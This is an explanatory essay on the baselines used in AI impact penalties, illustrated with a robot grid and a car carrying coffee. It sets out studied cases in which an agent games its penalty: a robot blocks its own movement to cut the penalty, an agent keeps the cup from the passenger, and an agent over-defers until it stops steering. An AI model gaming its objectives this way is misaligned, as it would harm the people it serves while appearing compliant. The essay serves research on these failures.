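In the example, a robot moves on a grid with a blue button and a red button. It earns its task reward for reaching the blue button. The red button matters only as the single auxiliary goal in an attainable utility penalty, so the robot incurs a penalty whenever a move takes it closer to or further from that button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one. A 46-step detour stays at least 7 squares away, so the penalty is lower, but the reward is worth less because it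 arrives later.

Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, the direction of the red button, for a certain number of turns. It incurs one penalty, because the red button has become harder to reach. It can then walk directly to the blue button without further penalty, because while the block lasts, a step nearer to the red button does not let the robot press it any sooner than a noop would. For the robot, this is better than either route. It was never going to move south, and it gives up the option only because the penalty depends on what it could do.

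The post's argument applies to the inaction, initial state and stepwise baselines. The title mentions the first two, but the opening describes an argument against the stepwise baseline, and Armstrong's comment on Krakovna's post also named only that one. With the older inaction and initial state baselines, the comparison robot stays where it started, and the real robot can lower its penalty by making sure it cannot reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

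*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong's follow-up, concludes that the inconsistency comes from the deviation measure, not from the stepwise baseline's restart at every turn. Attainable utility measures how well the agent could do at each goal if it chose the best actions, so an agent can change the result by restricting its own actions. A measure that did not depend on the agent's choices in this way, such as one based on air pressure in Dhaka, would give the agent no reason to restrict itself under any of the three baselines.

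Armstrong qualified this by noting that, instead of saying the robot has lost the ability to go south, we can say it is in a special state where trying to go south has the same effect as a noop. Under this description, its set of actions never changes, so it meets the formal definition of time-consistency, but it still has the same reason to put itself in that state.

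## What could replace doing nothing as the default

A baseline needs a default policy, a rule for what the agent does in the comparison world, but the formula doesn't require that rule to be the noop. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues suggested a better default for the winding road, in which the comparison car follows the road.

### Following the road

The comparison car now stays on the road at every bend without spilling the coffee. Both goals in the earlier calculation are worth 1 in this baseline, instead of 0 as they were with the noop. The penalty is therefore 0 for careful steering, 1/2 for spilling the coffee and 1 for crashing, in both the truncated and absolute forms. If staying on the road earns r per time step, the three options yield r, r − β/2 and −β respectively. Careful steering has the highest total for every positive β, so designers who find that the car spills coffee can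 raise β without making its behavior worse.

This default also removes the related faults. Across 1,000 bends, the careful driver's total penalty falls from 1,000 to 0. An agent that spills its coffee at the first bend incurs a penalty of 1/2 only once, because from the next step on the comparison car has no coffee either. The scaling that Turner and colleagues used also works again, because it now divides by 2 instead of by almost zero.

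Krakovna and colleagues warned that such a default can be hard to define without reference to the task. They define the noop as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step, a definition that applies in a car, a kitchen or a hospital. Following the road is a possible default only for driving, and it isn't enough even there, as the red light example showed. Designers would have to add rules for traffic signals, pedestrians and roadworks, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

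The agent may do badly anything that the default policy does badly. Suppose the road-following policy brakes so sharply that it spills all the coffee. The baseline is then a working car without coffee, so spilling incurs no penalty in either form. Careful steering incurs a penalty of 1/2 in the absolute form, which again favours the careless driver.

### The default inside the rollouts

Designers who use rollouts need a default both for the single action that the comparison replaces and for everything the two simulated cars do afterwards. The table gives the absolute penalties for all four combinations on a road where one noop is fatal, with averaged rollouts and γ = 0.99 as before.

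| Replaced action | Rollouts | Careful steering | Spilling | Crashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | Noops | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Noop | Follow the road | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Follow the road | Noops | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Follow the road | Follow the road | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Changing only the rollouts, which Turner had blamed, leaves the penalty for careful steering twice as large as the penalty for spilling. Changing only the replaced action ranks the options correctly but makes the penalties a hundred times too small, because both simulated cars leave the road one step later and lose their coffee anyway. Multiplying β by 100 would correct this for the coffee, but it would also multiply the penalty for knocking down a letter box, which stays down whether or not the cars crash.

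Lindner and colleagues proposed that the rollout from the actual state could use the agent's current policy, and considered inaction the logical choice for the rollout from the baseline. In the car example, this is worse than using noops in both rollouts, because the actual car drives on in its simulation while the comparison car crashes, even if time steps are short. When there are 20 time steps in which the agent could still save the comparison car, the penalty is 0.82 for careful steering and 0.5 for a spill. Noops in both rollouts at least penalized the spill more.

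Using the agent's policy in both rollouts has a different weakness, because the penalty then depends on the flaws in that policy. If the policy would spill the coffee at the next bend anyway, spilling it now adds a penalty of only 0.005.

### Trained and written policies

In a comment on Krakovna's 2020 post, published under the name Vika, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the stepwise default in every state. This policy would represent what normally happens. Attainable utility would then perform policy improvement, the reinforcement learning term for starting from a policy that works and making it better.

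The dumber policy doesn't have to drive well. Suppose it never crashes but spills the coffee with probability p at each bend, with one bend per time step. Without rollouts, the absolute penalty is p/2 for careful steering and (1 − p)/2 for a spill, so spilling is penalized more as long as p is below 1/2. Rollouts require a more reliable policy because the risk of a spill accumulates over the simulated steps. With p = 0.1, the coffee lasts ten bends on average in simulation, and the penalty for a real spill drops from 0.45 to about 0.04.

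It is less clear what the policy should learn from. If designers train it on the task reward, it has no incentive to protect the coffee, because the coffee doesn't affect the reward. If they train it on recordings of human drivers, it learns whatever precautions those drivers happened to take.

Experts could instead write a policy they know is safe, though Lindner and colleagues cautioned that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Something similar exists for cars. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a standard under which a self-driving car that meets a complex situation gives its driver 10 seconds to take over. If the driver doesn't react, the car flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops.

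The expert policy works as a default on the winding road as long as the car can hold its lane while it waits and slows down. The simulated car ends up stationary with a full cup, so the penalties are again 0, 1/2 and 1, and the policy doesn't need to know where the car is going. But it fails in a case Beckers and colleagues describe, where a stationary car blocks the highway and the self-driving car will hit it within 8 seconds. The policy waits 10 seconds for the driver, so the car crashes, and in this state the policy is no better as a baseline than the noop.

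### What people expected the agent to do

Another way to get a normal driver into the comparison world is to base that world on what people expect. Rohin Shah proposed this to Krakovna in an online discussion of a Future of Life Institute podcast (2020) on which Shah had been a guest.

Krakovna called stepwise inaction the natural way to single out one agent's effect on a person. Suppose that on a crowded bus one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. To find the first passenger's impact, you compare the ride with one on which that passenger did nothing. Your wallet is stolen in both cases, so the theft isn't part of the first passenger's impact. Shah thought it more natural to compare with what you had expected the passenger to do. Both comparisons give the same result here, since nobody expects a particular stranger to step on their foot.

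Shah pointed out that the stepwise baseline compares the other drivers with drivers who have all gone comatose. In that world there are accidents everywhere and you are stuck in an enormous traffic jam, so everyone who keeps driving has a huge impact on you. If you instead measure impact against what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who falls comatose and causes an accident has a large one.

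Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline had problems, but replied that under the initial inaction baseline the other driver never left the garage. Shah wasn't convinced, because a reinforcement learning episode has a definite start, but it is hard to say when a person's inaction should begin. Shah also argued that if nobody ever left the garage, the roads would always be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of being unable to drive at 120 miles per hour.

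For the agent with the coffee, the expectation baseline gives 0, 1/2 and 1 if the passenger expects a competent driver. It also handles the cases where the two inaction baselines differed. People expect a car to stop at a red light, someone leaving the house to close the door, and a rescued vase to stay off the conveyor belt. These expectations already reflect the distinction between means and purposes, which is missing from the state of the world.

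But that information has to come from people. Krakovna objected that expectations are subjective, hard to elicit, and may not be well defined, since a person can be surprised by something and still feel that they should have seen it coming. Expectations also adapt. A passenger whose coffee spills every morning will stop expecting to drink it, and the agent's penalty for the spill will disappear. Shah accepted that there was no clear way to write this baseline in code. Shah had proposed it to explain what people find impactful and had no strong opinion on the best baseline for preventing catastrophes.

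### The present moment

Using the current state as the baseline does not require simulating a driver. Just before the bend, the car and the coffee are intact, so the penalties are again 0, 1/2 and 1. Turner's objection about shutdown applies to a car as much as to any other machine.

The coffee example shows a second fault. If the passenger drinks the coffee, the cup is emptier than it was a moment ago, and the agent incurs a penalty of 1/2 for something it didn't cause. This gives it a reason to keep the cup out of the passenger's reach, which is the same interference as taking the sushi off the belt. With a road-following default, the passenger drinks the coffee in the comparison world too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Krakovna made a similar point with the bus example, where the moment before you boarded is the right comparison for everything that happened to you on the ride but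 not for what a single passenger did.

### Whether the baseline should be safe

These proposals reflect a disagreement over whether a baseline should be safe or only show what happens by default. adamShimi, the reader who had suggested the current state, asked whether an impact measure should also evaluate its baseline, so that an agent would depart from a bad default and keep to a good one. Krakovna answered that impact measures don't do this. If someone dies while the agent is not deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

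Krakovna and colleagues formalized this view in their 2020 paper. Their method rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, where each task is to reach a particular state of the world. In a deterministic environment, a task that would take n steps from the actual state and n′ steps from the baseline state adds γ^max(n, n′) to the reward. A task that is impossible from the baseline state adds nothing, whatever the agent does.

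They then set the task reward to zero and ask whether any policy would earn more than the default policy. If one would, the agent has an incentive to interfere. They prove that under their method, no policy earns more than the default in a deterministic environment.

The proof holds for any default policy, including one that leads to a fatal crash. If the default policy wrecks the car, every future task that needs the car or the coffee contributes 0, so the agent earns no more for steering carefully than for crashing. By the paper's definition, an agent with no task would be interfering if it took the wheel to prevent the crash. The paper leaves the choice of default policy to future work and notes that even doing nothing is hard to express as a policy in an environment without a noop action.

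Lindner and colleagues' requirement that the baseline be safe matters only where inaction is dangerous. Whether it matters in the car example depends on how the car came to be moving.

If the agent set the car in motion, Krakovna and colleagues' argument doesn't excuse the crash, since the car is approaching a bend only because the agent drove it there. Applied consistently, their view leaves the comparison car in the garage, where their preference for initial inaction also puts it. The garage is safe, so Lindner and colleagues could accept this baseline too.

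The two views give different answers if a human driver faints at the wheel and the agent switches on at that moment. Without the agent, the car really would have crashed. Under the view of Krakovna and colleagues, the spilled coffee is therefore not a side effect, which is defensible because the driver is better off than if the agent had stayed off. But the agent could have saved the coffee too. With a crash as the baseline, the penalty gives it no reason to do so, and the absolute form of the penalty gives it a reason not to. A safe baseline penalizes the spill by 1/2. It is the better choice for a designer who wants a careful rescue, though it no longer measures only what the agent made worse.

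### A default level of well-being

In the philosophy of causation, the spilled coffee is a case of preemption, where one cause produces a result before another can. Beckers and colleagues discuss an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so a simple comparison of the two outcomes implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The agent on the winding road escapes a penalty for the coffee for the same reason.

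Their definition of harm avoids this in two steps. First, their test of causation lets them hold some actual facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman, and if that stays fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack. Second, they compare the person's actual outcome with a default utility, which is a level of well-being. An action harms a person if the outcome is below that level and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

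Suppose the passenger's utility is 1 for a safe ride with coffee, 1/2 for a safe ride without it and 0 for a crash, and the default utility is 1. Spilling the coffee and crashing both harm the passenger, because careful steering would have led to a better outcome. Careful steering harms nobody, since its utility is not below the default. The noop is only one of the alternatives, so its consequences don't set the standard for harm.

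Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to the blocked highway. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, whose utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the car had done nothing and hit the stationary car, and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. Hitting the fence is therefore 0.5 better for him than doing nothing. Their definition still counts it as harm, because it holds fixed that the self-driving car misses the stationary one, and in that case Bob would have been unhurt without the fence. But they do not call this strict harm, since the real alternative was worse. Bob says he could have swerved around the stationary car if his car had alerted him. If he is right, alerting him was a better alternative, and the car strictly harmed him.

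Beckers and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Richens, Beard and Thompson, who define harm relative to a default action, which means the default action can never be harmful. They object that a doctor who follows clinical guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction, and the patient has surely suffered harm. Similarly, if the noop is the default, the definition cannot count it as harmful even when it makes the car crash.

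Their definition uses two parts to do what impact measures do with one baseline state. The test of causation excludes what the agent did not bring about, which is what Krakovna and colleagues wanted from a baseline, and the default utility sets a standard of comparison that need not be as bad as a wreck. But someone has to choose that utility, which is the kind of judgement impact measures were supposed to spare designers, and Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for making it. They think that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

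### Defaults for present-day agents

Recent work has not settled on a replacement. Both the stepwise noop of *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* and the inaction baseline described in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* lead to a wreck when an agent takes over a moving car on a winding road.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let designers choose a different baseline action for each state. They adapt attainable utility to AI agents that act over many steps, and replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller models or safety checks, that score every possible action. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline action's scores. They describe the baseline action as a safe fallback, which could be a noop, a decision to defer, or the action that does the least harm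 by some known measure.

The safety of the baseline action matters more in this method than in earlier ones, because the penalty weight λ changes as the agent works. It rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, and above a certain value the agent always takes the baseline action. The limit on bad outcomes therefore depends on that action being safe.

This mechanism can fail badly on a winding road if the baseline action is a noop. Suppose one overseer scores the state of the car and another scores the coffee, each from 0 to 1, so that the penalty is 2 for careful steering and 1 for steering that spills the coffee. If staying on the road is worth r, the agent prefers spilling to careful steering whenever λ is above 0, and prefers the noop once λ reaches r. If spills and crashes both count as bad outcomes, then over a series of trips each spill raises λ until the agent stops steering,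 and each crash after that raises λ further.

Deferring to a human avoids this problem only if the human has time to respond, and Bob did not. Using the least harmful action as the default works in the bend, because that action is careful steering. The penalties become 0 for careful steering, 1 for spilling the coffee and 2 for crashing. But to identify the least harmful action, designers need a measure of harm that already includes the coffee.
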